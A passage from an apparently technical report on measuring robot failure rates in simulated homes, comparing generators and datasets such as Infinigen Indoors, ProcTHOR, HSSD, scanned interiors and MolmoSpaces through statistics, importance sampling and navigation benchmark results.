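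The search uses hard constraints and scored preferences. An arrangement must meet the hard constraints, such as a minimum distance between two objects. The preferences score some permitted arrangements higher than others, and each preference has a weight that determines how much it counts.

The search method is simulated annealing. At each step, the optimizer proposes a random change to the current arrangement. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the change would worsen the score. The optimizer accepts it with probability

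$$\min\!\left(1,\; e^{-\Delta/T}\right)$$

The optimizer always accepts an improvement, because its $\Delta$ is negative. How often it accepts a change for the worse depends on the temperature $T$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.001 over the run.

Suppose the optimizer proposes turning an armchair away from the television. The move breaks no hard constraint but worsens the score by 0.1 (an invented figure). At the initial temperature of 0.25, the acceptance probability is $e^{-0.1/0.25} = e^{-0.4} = 0.67$. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.41, which is below 0.67, so it accepts the move.

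Later in the run, when the temperature has dropped to 0.02, the optimizer proposes the same move for another armchair. The acceptance probability is now $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Another draw of 0.41 is far above that, so this armchair stays as it was. At the final temperature of 0.001, the probability is $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero.

Accepting bad moves early helps the optimizer escape mediocre arrangements that no single change would improve. By the end it accepts almost only improvements, so few small changes would improve the finished room under the rules. In a real household, by contrast, someone might drag a chair into the hallway to change a light bulb and forget about it for a week. If the rules penalize a chair in the hallway, the optimizer will usually move it before the run ends, so a robot tested in these homes will seldom have to get past one.

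### Why the probability of a home has no usable formula

Infinigen Indoors lowers the temperature during simulated annealing and stops after a set number of steps, so its output does not follow the simple distribution below. If the temperature $T$ stayed fixed, the optimizer proposed every change as often as its reverse, and the run never ended, each arrangement would appear with a frequency proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $E$ is its total penalty under the rules. A tester could then calculate how much likelier one arrangement was than another, even without knowing the constant of proportionality.

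What remains is a sum over everything that could have happened inside the program. Let $u$ be the full list of random draws that the program makes in one run, $\pi(u)$ the probability of that list, and $G(u)$ the home that results. The generator's distribution is then

$$g(h) = \sum_{u\,:\,G(u) = h} \pi(u)$$

Evaluating this for a single home requires finding every sequence of proposals, acceptances and rejections that ends in exactly that home. *Hello Room* is about how to run the program, but *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) describes the same difficulty for a program that generates an agent's path, where the probability of an output is an intractable integral over thousands of internal random choices. Running the generator many times and counting how often a home appears does not help either, because two runs almost never produce the same home.

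Every importance weight includes $g(h)$, in the denominator if Infinigen Indoors supplies the test homes and in the numerator if it supplies the base distribution. A tester can't calculate the weight in either case.

### Weighting the random numbers instead

There is a way round this when the tester wants the generator failure rate $P_G$. The probability of a home is out of reach, but the probability of a list of random draws is not. *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) writes the probability of a program run as a product with one factor for each group of random choices, given the choices before it. The tester can therefore change the odds of the draws, use some other distribution $q(u)$, and weight each run by $\pi(u)/q(u)$:

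$$P_G = \sum_u \pi(u)\, f(G(u)) = \sum_u q(u)\,\frac{\pi(u)}{q(u)}\, f(G(u))$$

The home's own probability $g(h)$ has dropped out. It doesn't matter how many other lists of draws would have led to the same home.

Software for this exists in other fields. *Improvements to Inference Compilation for Probabilistic Programming in Large-Scale Scientific Simulators* (2017) presents a library that redirects a simulator's calls for random numbers, records each draw with its probability, and does importance sampling without rewriting the model. *Hijacking Malaria Simulators with Probabilistic Programming* (2019) applies the idea to epidemic simulators, replacing the built-in random-number calls through a few small changes to the source code. The same changes should be possible in Infinigen Indoors, whose code is public.

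The kitchen rule is a convenient place to try importance sampling. A robot told to fetch a mug may do worse in a home without a kitchen, so the tester wants more of those homes. For homes with one dining room, the tester lowers the probability of a kitchen from 0.8 to 0.5. A run with a kitchen then gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and a run without one gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. All other draws, including those inside the optimizer, keep their usual probabilities, which cancel out of the ratio.

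This works well for a few early choices with an obvious meaning, but badly for the optimizer's own random numbers, which determine much of the layout. Nobody can tell by looking at the 700th draw whether a higher value would put a chair in the robot's way, because its effect depends on everything before it. The weights also become more uneven as the tester changes more draws. If each changed draw raises the average squared weight by 1 percent, a thousand of them raise it by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. By the usual rule of thumb, 100,000 weighted rollouts would then give about as much information as five equally weighted ones.

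Infinigen Indoors retries when certain steps fail, and changing the odds of a draw can change how often it retries. The tester therefore has to include the draws from failed attempts in the weight, or the estimate will be biased.

The more serious limitation is that all of this recovers $P_G$, not the population failure rate $P_H$. Reweighting the results to match real homes one by one would require knowing how likely the generator is to produce each home, and that probability is a sum nobody can evaluate. A tester can still generate a thousand homes, count how many have, say, more than 50 objects, and compare that share with the share in real homes. This comparison covers only the features someone chose to count.

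### Longer runs give fuller rooms

The distribution also depends on computing time. According to Raistrick and colleagues, scenes contain 28.94 objects on average after the standard run and 49.65 after a 100-minute run. The rules are the same in both. The difference is probably partly because the scoring weights reward additional small objects, so an optimizer with more steps adds more of them.

Running the optimizer for longer adds objects to a scene, which can raise the rate of any failure that involves bumping into things. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of knocking over each object, independently of the others. In a scene with 29 objects, it knocks over at least one in $1 - 0.999^{29}$ = 2.9 percent of rollouts. With 50 objects, the figure is 4.9 percent. The failure rate is about 70 percent higher, even though the policy and the rules are unchanged.

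ProcTHOR has hand-written clutter settings that readers can look up and dispute. In Infinigen Indoors, the clutter level depends partly on how much computing time the user allows. The *Hello Room* guide describes a fast setting that the lab says "sacrifices quality for speed", and advises removing it for a more complex and realistic arrangement. The guide's example commands use the fast setting and still take 8 to 13 minutes for one furnished room. Users can also set the number of optimizer steps separately for large, medium and small objects. One example command, meant for debugging or tailored datasets, allows only 30 steps each for large and small objects.

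*ProcFunc* (Raistrick, Kayan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new programming library for 3D generation, reports how long the older system takes. With default settings and ordinary surface detail, one Infinigen Indoors living room took 17.9 minutes on four processor cores. At that speed, 10,000 rooms would keep the four cores busy for about four months, whereas ProcTHOR generated 10,000 houses in an hour on a bigger workstation. Testers can spread the work over many machines or test several tasks in each room, but they still have an obvious incentive to shorten the generation runs. *Hello Room* recommends single rooms for large datasets, which excludes any failure that happens as a robot moves between rooms.

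Updates to the software have changed the distribution too. Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *CHANGELOG* lists several changes that could alter a robot's failure rate:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.5.0 | New settings for clutter, and fewer excessively cluttered scenes |
| 1.8.1 | Fix for a bug that had made the solver ignore some hard constraints, including minimum distances; less solving time for small objects |
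| 1.9.0 | Fix for televisions, monitors and sinks that faced backwards |
| 1.9.1 | Houses with several storeys off by default |

The entry for 1.8.1 is the most troubling for anyone with older results. Before that release, the program could place two objects closer together than its own rules allowed, so a robot may have faced gaps that were too narrow. A failure rate measured in Infinigen Indoors should be reported with the version number and solver settings, because nobody can reproduce the homes without them.

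### Rooms that look real

Raistrick and colleagues (2024) checked the realism of their generated scenes by asking crowdworkers which ones they preferred. The paper's appendix describes this study but does not report how many judgements the team collected, so readers cannot work out how much of any preference might be due to chance.

A later paper, *M3DLayout* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), assembled 21,367 room layouts to train models that generate rooms from text. About 65 percent came from Infinigen, 27 percent from professional interior designs and 8 percent from scans. Around 200 people rated 1,000 randomly chosen layouts from 1 to 5, with two people rating each layout. The layouts averaged 4.42 for rationality, and 94 percent scored 4 or higher. These scores cover the whole mixture, but such a high average would be hard to reach if most of the Infinigen rooms looked absurd.

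High ratings are good evidence that a generator avoids obvious mistakes, like a toilet in the kitchen, but not that it produces each kind of room as often as it occurs in real homes. Raters judge whether a single room makes sense, and they can't tell from that room whether similar rooms are found in 2 percent of homes or 40 percent. A generator that produced only tidy living rooms with the sofa facing the television could get excellent scores.

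The wrong rooms may even get higher ratings. A photograph of a real teenager's bedroom might score poorly on "layout rationality", and a team that tuned its generator to please raters would end up removing rooms like it, which are some of the most useful for testing a robot's safety.

### Counting what is in the rooms

Object counts can be compared more directly. Zhang and colleagues counted the objects in their Infinigen rooms and in rooms from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of real interiors in which people have labelled the objects. Dividing their totals by the number of rooms gives the averages for large and small objects:

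| | Infinigen rooms | Matterport3D rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rooms | 13,929 | 1,684 |
| Objects per room | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Large furniture per room | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Small objects per room | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| Share of objects that are small | 68.5% | 39.4% |

The generated rooms contain more than twice as many objects as the scanned ones, and small objects account for nearly all of the difference. Both have similar amounts of large furniture, which is mildly encouraging for robots that mainly need to move around without collisions.

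The scans don't establish that Infinigen's rooms are too cluttered, because people who label scans tend to mark the bed and the wardrobe but may skip the pens, and some small objects may be too blurred to recognise. Zhang and colleagues list incomplete object coverage among the weaknesses of scan datasets. The real rooms would have had as many small objects as the generated ones if only 27 percent of theirs were labelled, which doesn't seem impossible.

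The selection of rooms also differs. Zhang and colleagues removed rare object categories from the scans and dropped rooms with fewer than two objects. They set up Infinigen to produce only bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and bathrooms, and then discarded rooms with abnormal layouts. The scans include other kinds of room, such as entrance halls, which normally hold less than kitchens.

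The 30 lived-in homes that Xu and colleagues copied in detail have about 40 objects per room, including furniture. By object count, Infinigen's rooms are twice as full as the real rooms labeled in Matterport3D but a third emptier than the rooms in these homes. The two sets of real rooms differ from each other by more than either differs from Infinigen, probably in large part because one team counted much more carefully. Until someone applies a single counting rule to generated and real rooms, it will remain unknown whether Infinigen's rooms are too full or too empty.

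Matching the total number of objects would not be enough either, because a robot's failures also depend on what the objects are and where they lie. Small decorative items such as shelf trinkets and stacks of books dominate the list of most frequent categories in *M3DLayout*, and 97 percent of the small objects in that dataset come from Infinigen. A robot can drive past a shelf of trinkets without trouble, but a charging cable on the floor could stop it while adding only one object to the total.

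### Releases aimed at robots

*Infinigen-Sim* (Joshi, Han and colleagues, 2025), from the Princeton lab, bears more directly on robot testing. It adds generators for doors, fridges, dishwashers, toasters and lamps with working hinges, levers and buttons, and a tool that exports them to common robot simulators. The generators build each object directly from random draws, without an optimizer, so a tester who knows the distribution of each parameter can weight a door by its parameters.

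The distribution used to generate doors can change the failure rate a test measures. The door generator has 39 continuous parameters, and Joshi and colleagues single out two that affect how a robot opens a door with a lever. The length of the handle affects where the robot can grip, and the distance from the handle's hinge to the door's hinge sets the arc its hand has to follow. The paper shows a default distribution for the two parameters next to a much wider one, and users can set their own. In a test that used the wide distribution, odd doors would be as common as ordinary ones, so the failure rate would apply to a building with many odd doors.

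Joshi and colleagues did not use generated objects in their final tests of the trained robots. In simulation, they trained one policy on three doors from PartNet-Mobility, a hand-annotated collection, and another on the same three plus 44 generated doors. They then tested both on three other PartNet doors, and the policy trained on more doors did better. The results for toasters and fridges were similar, with five test objects each. This is reasonable evidence that generated objects help with training, but three doors are far too few to estimate how often a robot will fail at doors in general.

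The other release is a complete rewrite. Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *Infinigen 2.0* describes an alpha-stage system for computer vision and robotics research, with a limited set of objects and simple room arrangements. According to the changelog, a recent alpha version added furnished houses with three to eight rooms. The rewrite runs on ProcFunc, whose example room generator lines objects up front to back or side to side, checks for collisions, and samples a new placement if one fails, without using simulated annealing.

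ProcFunc could make the distribution much easier to work with. Its tracer follows a generator's code without doing the slow graphics work and lists the random choices with their distributions, usually in less than a second. A user can then change those distributions, for example by replacing every bell curve with a uniform range. For generators that the tracer can handle, a tester would have the list of draws and probabilities that importance sampling needs, and there would be far fewer draws than in an annealing run. The weights would still have to account for failed placements.

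The new rooms are also fuller. *ProcFunc* reports an average of 60.1 objects in living rooms from the new generator and 31.9 in those from Infinigen Indoors. These counts include more than furniture and clutter, because the generators still produce 18.5 and 22.9 objects per room, respectively, when object generation is off. Subtracting these leaves roughly 42 objects in the new living rooms and 9 in the old ones, a more than fourfold difference between two generators from the same lab. *ProcFunc* does not compare either generator's rooms with a count from real living rooms.

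## HSSD: designer-made homes compared with scans of real ones

ProcTHOR has been compared with real interiors more systematically than Infinigen Indoors has. In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) applied the same measures to ProcTHOR, scans of real buildings and HSSD, a new collection of houses, then ran the same navigation policies in all three.

HSSD contains 211 furnished houses. People designed them in Floorplanner, a web tool for interior design, and realtors made most of the layouts by re-creating real houses. Professional 3D artists made the objects, usually copying a specific product from a real brand. Khanna and colleagues separated the houses into objects and got 18,656 distinct models, over ten times as many as in ProcTHOR's library.

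Unlike ProcTHOR and Infinigen Indoors, HSSD is a fixed sample, not a generator. If a tester uses every house equally often, the failure rate is

$$P_{\text{HSSD}} = \frac{1}{211}\sum_{i=1}^{211} f(h_i)$$

Each of HSSD's 211 houses has probability 1/211, and every other home has probability zero. Importance weights are easy to compute because the tester knows these probabilities exactly, which is impossible with Infinigen Indoors. If the collection has too few small houses, the tester can give those few more weight, as pollsters do with groups that seldom answer surveys.

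The number of houses also limits precision. Suppose the 211 houses were a random sample from a larger population, and a policy's failure rate varied from house to house with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). The standard error from the choice of houses would be 15/√211, or about 1 point, and more rollouts in the same houses would not reduce it. With the 40 houses that Khanna and colleagues use for validation, it would be 2.4 points. If one home in 200 were of a particular kind, a random sample of 211 would include none of that kind about 35 percent of the time.

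### Homes that nobody drew

A house gets into HSSD only if someone had a reason to draw it, so the collection is not a random sample. Realtors usually draw a house to sell or let it, so social housing, rooms in shared flats, and houses where a family has lived for forty years are probably rarer in HSSD than in real life. Realtors also want the house to look attractive, so they have little reason to include laundry.

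HSSD's houses are large, averaging about 11 rooms and 280 square metres of floor. These averages come from the totals of 2,351 rooms and 59,400 square metres given in *Physicl Scenes* (Liu, Jauhri and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer collection of artist-made scenes. Failure rates measured in houses this large would be a poor guide to how often a robot fails in a studio flat.

For the navigation tests, Khanna and colleagues also removed all interior doors, people and animals, and kept the outside doors shut. They dropped three of the 125 training houses because the boundary between indoors and outdoors was unclear.

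The real interiors in the comparison are also a selected sample. The main reference is HM3DSem, the part of HM3D with human-labelled objects. Matterport, a company that makes 3D cameras, asked its customers to donate the scans. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues point out in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* that this limits the collection to owners who could afford a camera costing about 3,000 dollars. They rejected scans with people in view, with many closed doors, or with objects that moved during the scan. The volunteers who screened the candidates also looked for realistic, dense furnishing. HM3D includes some spaces that are not homes, including offices, restaurants, gyms and a nightclub.

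The second reference is Matterport3D (MP3D), which has more large public and commercial spaces. Neither collection is a fair sample of homes, so a synthetic house that resembles the scans may still be unlike most homes. Realtors also use Matterport cameras for virtual tours, so the scans and HSSD may share a bias towards homes tidied for visitors.

### Objects, floor area and clutter

The averages per scene come from Khanna and colleagues, except for the density row, which divides their object counts by their navigable areas.

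| Average per scene | ProcTHOR | HSSD | HM3DSem scans | MP3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74.7 | 329.7 | 327.5 | 565.0 |
| Kinds of object | 40.5 | 61.5 | 103.9 | 95.5 |
| Navigable area (m²) | 67.4 | 252.2 | 114.4 | 328.4 |
| Objects per navigable m² | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Clutter measure | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Navigation complexity | 10.0 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 12.8 |

HSSD scenes have almost exactly as many objects as HM3DSem scenes, while ProcTHOR scenes have less than a quarter as many. But HSSD scenes have more than twice the floor area of HM3DSem scenes, so they are less than half as dense, and only slightly denser than ProcTHOR scenes. Object density is more likely to affect a robot crossing a room than the total number of objects in the house.

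HSSD is also further from HM3DSem than ProcTHOR is in average navigable area, clutter and navigation complexity. Khanna and colleagues describe HSSD's scene dimensions as closer to real ones, based on how the areas are distributed. ProcTHOR's houses cluster at small sizes, while those in HSSD and the scans vary widely. The averages support that description only when MP3D is the reference, and even then ProcTHOR is closer on clutter.

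AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport Dataset* defines clutter as the area of all modelled surfaces within half a metre of where a robot can go, divided by the area where it can go. The robot is a cylinder 10 centimetres in radius and 1.5 metres tall. Because the measure uses surface area instead of counting loose objects, walls and wardrobes raise the score a lot and a charging cable adds almost nothing. The single rooms of AI2-iTHOR have only 46 objects each but score 9.6, the highest in the comparison, probably because a robot in a small room is always near a wall.

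The measure may also exaggerate the clutter of synthetic homes. A modelled wardrobe can have a back and inner surfaces that a scanner would never capture. HSSD's higher score is therefore weak evidence that a robot would have less room to move in its homes than in scanned ones.

Navigation complexity, the last row of the table, is the largest ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance between two points in a scene. Khanna and colleagues used only pairs of points at least a metre apart. A high figure means a robot may have to take a long detour around walls to reach something nearby.

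Object counts differ between sources. AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* reports 661 objects per scene in HM3DSem, about twice the number in the table, where Khanna and colleagues left out walls and other parts of the building. The total for HSSD in *Physicl Scenes* works out to about 251 objects per house instead of 330. These differences are too small to explain ProcTHOR's shortage of objects, but the near-perfect match between HSSD and HM3DSem is partly coincidence.

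### Similar pictures and similar arrangements

Khanna and colleagues also compared what a camera would see, using two standard measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Both first run two sets of images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, which turns each image into a long list of numbers describing its content.

FID summarises each set of lists by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together, and then calculates

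$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The result is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance. KID compares images in pairs instead. It takes the average similarity of pairs within each set, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs with one image from each set. Lower scores are better on both measures.

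| Compared with real images from HM3D | FID | KID (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 88.5 | 78.0 |
| HSSD | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| MP3D | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| Gibson (another set of scans) | 18.4 | 12.8 |

HSSD's images are closer to the real ones than ProcTHOR's, but still more than twice as far from them as images of other real buildings are. The scores are a poor measure of layout. A kitchen with an absurd layout and photographic textures could score better than an ordinary kitchen drawn like a cartoon. Khanna and colleagues note that FID and KID depend on the rendering software as well as on the houses.

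They compared arrangements using the positions of objects rather than pictures. They took 28 kinds of object that appear in all the collections, such as beds, lamps and toasters, and counted how often the centres of each of the 378 possible pairs were less than a metre apart. They then ranked the pairs from most to least common in each collection and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

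| Rank correlation with | ProcTHOR | HSSD |
|---|---|---|
| HM3DSem | 0.083 | 0.219 |
| MP3D | 0.017 | 0.103 |

HSSD's correlation of 0.219 is better than ProcTHOR's, but weak for houses that mostly copy real ones. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since many pairs are rare everywhere and a few labels can change their order. Khanna and colleagues also grouped objects that tend to occur together and measured how much the groups overlapped with those in HM3DSem, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical groups. HSSD scored 0.40 and ProcTHOR 0.14.

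These statistics are the best reason to think that HSSD's rooms are arranged more like real ones. But they leave out most of what could make a robot fail, such as whether a chair and a table within a metre of each other leave enough room for it to pass.

Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model rate top-down views of the layouts in *Physicl Scenes* and other collections for realism, on a scale from 1 to 5. HSSD scored 3.09, Infinigen Indoors 2.55 and ProcTHOR 1.75. These scores agree with the co-occurrence results, but they have the same weakness as the human ratings of Infinigen's rooms.

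### The same policies in five collections

The strongest evidence in the HSSD paper comes from the robots' behaviour. The task is again ObjectNav, in which a simulated robot must find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet. The robot is 88 centimetres tall, has a colour camera, and knows its position and heading. It succeeds if it stops within 10 centimetres of a marked viewpoint near the object.

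Khanna and colleagues trained three policies on each collection, all with the same neural-network design, and tested them in houses not used for training. They converted ProcTHOR's houses to run in Habitat, the simulator they used for the other collections, so the same software rendered every house.

| Success in ObjectNav, by training set | Tested in iTHOR | ProcTHOR | HSSD | MP3D | HM3DSem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
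| iTHOR (single rooms) | 78.1% | 29.8% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| ProcTHOR (10,000 houses) | 67.0% | 80.7% | 31.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| HSSD (122 houses) | 27.5% | 9.6% | 54.8% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| MP3D (56 scans) | | | | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| HM3DSem (145 scans) | | | | 30.8% | 48.1% |

The ProcTHOR-trained policy fails in 19 percent of episodes in ProcTHOR, 69 percent in HSSD, 87 percent in HM3DSem and 92 percent in MP3D. A developer who measured only the ProcTHOR rate would greatly underestimate how often the robot fails to find an object, such as a sofa, in the other three sets of homes.

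The ranking also changes. In ProcTHOR's houses, the ProcTHOR-trained policy beats the HSSD-trained one by 71 points, but the HSSD-trained policy leads by almost 7 points in HM3DSem and by 6 in MP3D. (One passage in the paper gives the HSSD-trained policy's MP3D success as 12.6 percent instead of 14.4, but the order is the same either way.) These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs. Someone choosing between the policies by testing them in generated houses would have picked the one that did worse in scans of real buildings.

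### Familiarity and difficulty

The obvious objection is that each policy had an advantage in the kind of house it was trained in. ProcTHOR's test houses come from the same program as its training houses and use the same object models, so the 80.7 percent partly reflects familiarity. The reversal then shows only that a policy does well in the kind of house it was trained in, which was already expected. *MetaScenes* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports that a policy trained on digital replicas of scanned rooms outperformed a ProcTHOR-trained policy in unseen replicas.

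A fairer way to judge a collection is by whether it correctly ranks policies trained in other collections. The ProcTHOR-trained policy beat the iTHOR-trained one in HSSD and in both sets of scans. In ProcTHOR, the iTHOR-trained policy scored 20 points higher than the HSSD-trained one, but in the scans it scored much lower. iTHOR and ProcTHOR share their object models, which explains much of the error, but a tester who relied on ProcTHOR would still have ranked the two policies wrongly. These results favour HSSD as a test set, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three policies.

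Fine-tuning gives a rough way to separate the effect of unfamiliar homes from that of difficult ones. Khanna and colleagues further trained the ProcTHOR-trained policy in HM3DSem's training scans, and its success rate in the test scans rose from 12.5 to 48.3 percent. Most of that 36-point gain came from familiarity with scanned homes. The fine-tuned policy was still 32 points below the 80.7 percent that the original policy achieved in ProcTHOR.

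A policy first trained in HSSD reached almost the same success rate, 48.2 percent, and one trained only in HM3DSem reached 48.1 percent. HM3DSem seems to be harder than ProcTHOR even for policies trained there. HSSD is much closer to the scans in difficulty than ProcTHOR is, since the policy trained in HSSD succeeds in 54.8 percent of episodes in new HSSD houses. The training sets differ in size, so these gaps are only approximate.

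Some of the extra difficulty has an identifiable cause. Khanna and colleagues looked at 100 failures of the policy that they had trained in HSSD and fine-tuned in HM3DSem:

| Cause of failure in HM3DSem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Never searched the right part of the house | 33% |
| Stopped at something that was not the target | 19% |
| Target was on another floor | 14% |
| Saw the target but ignored it | 13% |
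| Stopped a few centimetres too far away | 8% |
| Reached a real target that nobody had labelled | 6% |
| Confused similar objects, such as an armchair and a sofa | 6% |

This policy fails in about 52 percent of episodes, so targets on another floor account for roughly 7 points and missing labels for 3. Neither problem can occur in ProcTHOR, because its generator leaves out stairs, which real homes can have, and records every object it places. The missing labels are errors in the scans. The other 22 points of the gap between 80.7 and 48.3 percent success are harder to explain. Trip length probably accounts for some of them, because ProcTHOR has many houses of one to three rooms where the target is close by.

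### What the size-matched runs can separate

HSSD's houses are much bigger than ProcTHOR's, and training in bigger houses might by itself improve a policy's performance in large scanned buildings. To test this, Khanna and colleagues chose 122 ProcTHOR houses whose navigable areas matched those of HSSD's 122 training houses as closely as possible. Both sets had 1,000 training episodes per house.

| Success after training in | HM3DSem | MP3D |
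|---|---|---|
| 122 HSSD houses | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| 122 ProcTHOR houses of matching size | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 ProcTHOR houses | 12.5% | 8.3% |

When house size and the number of houses are equal, the policy trained on HSSD succeeds in HM3DSem about twice as often as the one trained on ProcTHOR, so neither factor explains HSSD's advantage. Training on 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses closes only a third of the gap.

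Even in the matched sets, HSSD has more objects, which are also more varied and more realistic, as well as different room shapes and arrangements. Any of these could explain its advantage in training. A controlled experiment would furnish the same floor plans with objects from each library, or put the same furniture in different places. *SceneBloom* (2026), which also tests the realism of layouts directly, reports something close to the second. Policies trained on real scans, on houses with the floor objects shuffled within each room, and on houses planned by a language-model agent all succeeded in 32.5 to 34.4 percent of episodes in real HM3D homes. If that holds for other policies, HSSD's advantage in training comes more from its objects than from their positions. Positions could still matter in a test, since a robot that learns equally well from any arrangement can still get stuck in a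 bad one.

The look of the scans may also affect the results. In the cross-evaluation, the policy trained on 56 MP3D scans succeeded in 32.0 percent of episodes in HM3DSem, far more than the policies trained on either synthetic collection. MP3D has real layouts but also blurred textures and holes in its walls, and the policy may have learned to cope with these flaws as much as with real furniture.

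Image quality seems to matter less for simpler navigation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied policies that receive the coordinates of their goal and don't have to recognise anything. The policies' efficiency correlated weakly with the training collection's KID (between −0.30 and +0.02) but strongly with its total navigable area (between 0.82 and 0.97). The study used only four training collections, so a fifth could easily change both results.

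Scans also don't perfectly reproduce what a camera would see. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way of rendering real interiors to Habitat, Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. People found the results more realistic than ordinary scan images in 61.9 percent of 7,425 comparisons. The test scenes for the two methods come from different buildings, so the navigation results again combine the effects of rendering and layout. Rendering the same homes both ways and running one policy in each version would isolate the effect of rendering.

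### How newer policies do

The success rates in the cross-evaluation date from 2023, and policies have improved greatly since. *PSG-Nav* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for six systems in both HM3D and HSSD. All six use ready-made vision and language models without training on the task. The paper's own system, PSG-Nav, also keeps a record of its successes and mistakes from one episode to the next.

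| System | HM3D | HSSD | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | 39.2% | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| VoroNav | 42.0% | 41.0% | |
| L3MVN | 50.4% | 41.2% | 34.9% |
| ImagineNav | 53.0% | 51.0% | |
| BeliefMapNav | 61.4% | 65.2% | 37.3% |
| PSG-Nav | 66.1% | 67.9% | 44.8% |

The six systems rank in the same order in HSSD as in HM3D, and for five of them the success rates in the two datasets differ by less than four percentage points. None of these systems learned to navigate in HSSD's houses, so familiarity with those houses cannot explain the agreement. For this task, HSSD appears to be a reasonable substitute for HM3D's scans, at least for ranking systems.

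The agreement in absolute rates is less convincing. About 65 percent of HM3D scenes have several floors, according to *LERR-Nav* (2026), and 14.6 percent of HM3D validation episodes require a change of floor, according to *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026). PSG-Nav's flat maps are not designed for stairs. If it fails all of those episodes, its overall HM3D success rate of 66.1 percent implies a rate of 66.1 / 0.854, or about 77 percent, in the others, well above its rate in HSSD. Stairs may make HM3D harder while something else, perhaps the size of the houses, makes HSSD harder by a similar amount. A robot that could climb stairs, or one that worked only in single-storey homes, might get quite different results in the two collections.

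MP3D is harder for every system tested there. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) attributes this to poor scan quality and to holes in the walls, through which the robot sees the next room and then gets stuck trying to reach it. Such failures would not happen in a real house, so a scan can overstate the failure rate.

Policies with more training do even better. *VLingNav* (2026) reports 79.1 and 83.0 percent on two versions of the HM3D task and 58.9 percent in MP3D. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Embodied Agents Take Control* without doing any navigation training. They gave general-purpose AI models a camera view and a few movement commands, and ran each model in the same 100 episodes per collection. A human tester did the same episodes through the same interface.

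| Success under | GPT-6 Astra: HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D | Human: HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official rule | 81% | 91% | 66% | 85% | 89% | 71% |
| A rule that also accepts stops with the target in view | 94% | 95% | 89% | 97% | 93% | 85% |

Under the official rule, the robot must stop within a metre of a marked viewpoint, so a stop can count as a failure even when the robot is looking straight at a sofa. In MP3D, the model's failure rate falls from 34 to 11 percent when such stops count as successes. The human tester fails in 29 percent of episodes under the official rule, which suggests that many of the remaining failures come from the labels and the rule rather than the robot.

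None of these newer results includes a test in ProcTHOR, so they can't show whether the gap between its houses and the scans has narrowed for current policies. They also show that a small test set gives a less reliable estimate when failures are rare. In 100 episodes, a policy with a 5 percent failure rate fails about five times, so one missing label can change the estimate by about a fifth.

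## MolmoSpaces: success rates over 230,000 scenes

HSSD has 211 houses, which limits how precisely researchers can measure failure rates in them. *MolmoSpaces* describes a collection about a thousand times larger, along with MolmoSpaces-Bench, a benchmark that tests robot policies in its scenes. A team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), including several of ProcTHOR's authors, released both in February 2026. Most of the eight tasks involve picking up an object, putting it in or next to something, or opening a drawer, a fridge or a door.

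The collection combines five sets of scenes:

| Scene set | Scenes | Contents | Made by | Objects per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTwin | 1 | Copy of the team's real kitchen | Hand | 8 |
| MSCrafted | 120 | Single rooms | Hand | about 30 |
| MSProc | 12,000 | Houses of one to ten rooms | ProcTHOR's rules | about 72 |
| MSProcObja | 110,000 | Similar houses, more kinds of object | ProcTHOR's rules | about 60 or 105 |
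| MSMultiType | 110,000 | Homes, clinics, schools, shops and more | A language model | about 97 or 150 |

The paper gives two different object counts in separate tables for each of the two largest sets, so even the average amount of clutter is uncertain.

More than half of the collection uses ProcTHOR's hand-written probabilities. For MSProcObja, the team matched about 2,000 kinds of object from Objaverse, a large library of 3D models, to the most similar ProcTHOR types. ProcTHOR's rules still determine how often a mug, for example, appears on a table, and Objaverse adds variety in how the mugs look.

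Most MSMultiType scenes are not homes. The team's prompts to the language model each name one of 101 kinds of place and up to ten rooms. Residential buildings account for 19.1 percent of these prompts, healthcare for 12.8, schools for 12.7 and offices for 12.6. About 89,000 of the 230,000 MolmoSpaces scenes are therefore not homes, and even the residential group includes hostels, dormitories and small hotels.

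In 90 percent of the prompts, the team also asked for a particular style, often by describing an imaginary occupant such as a vinyl record collector. Another language model had chosen these occupants for interests that involve large, memorable objects, so rooms with striking collections are probably much more common in MSMultiType than in real buildings.

### The case for testing at this scale

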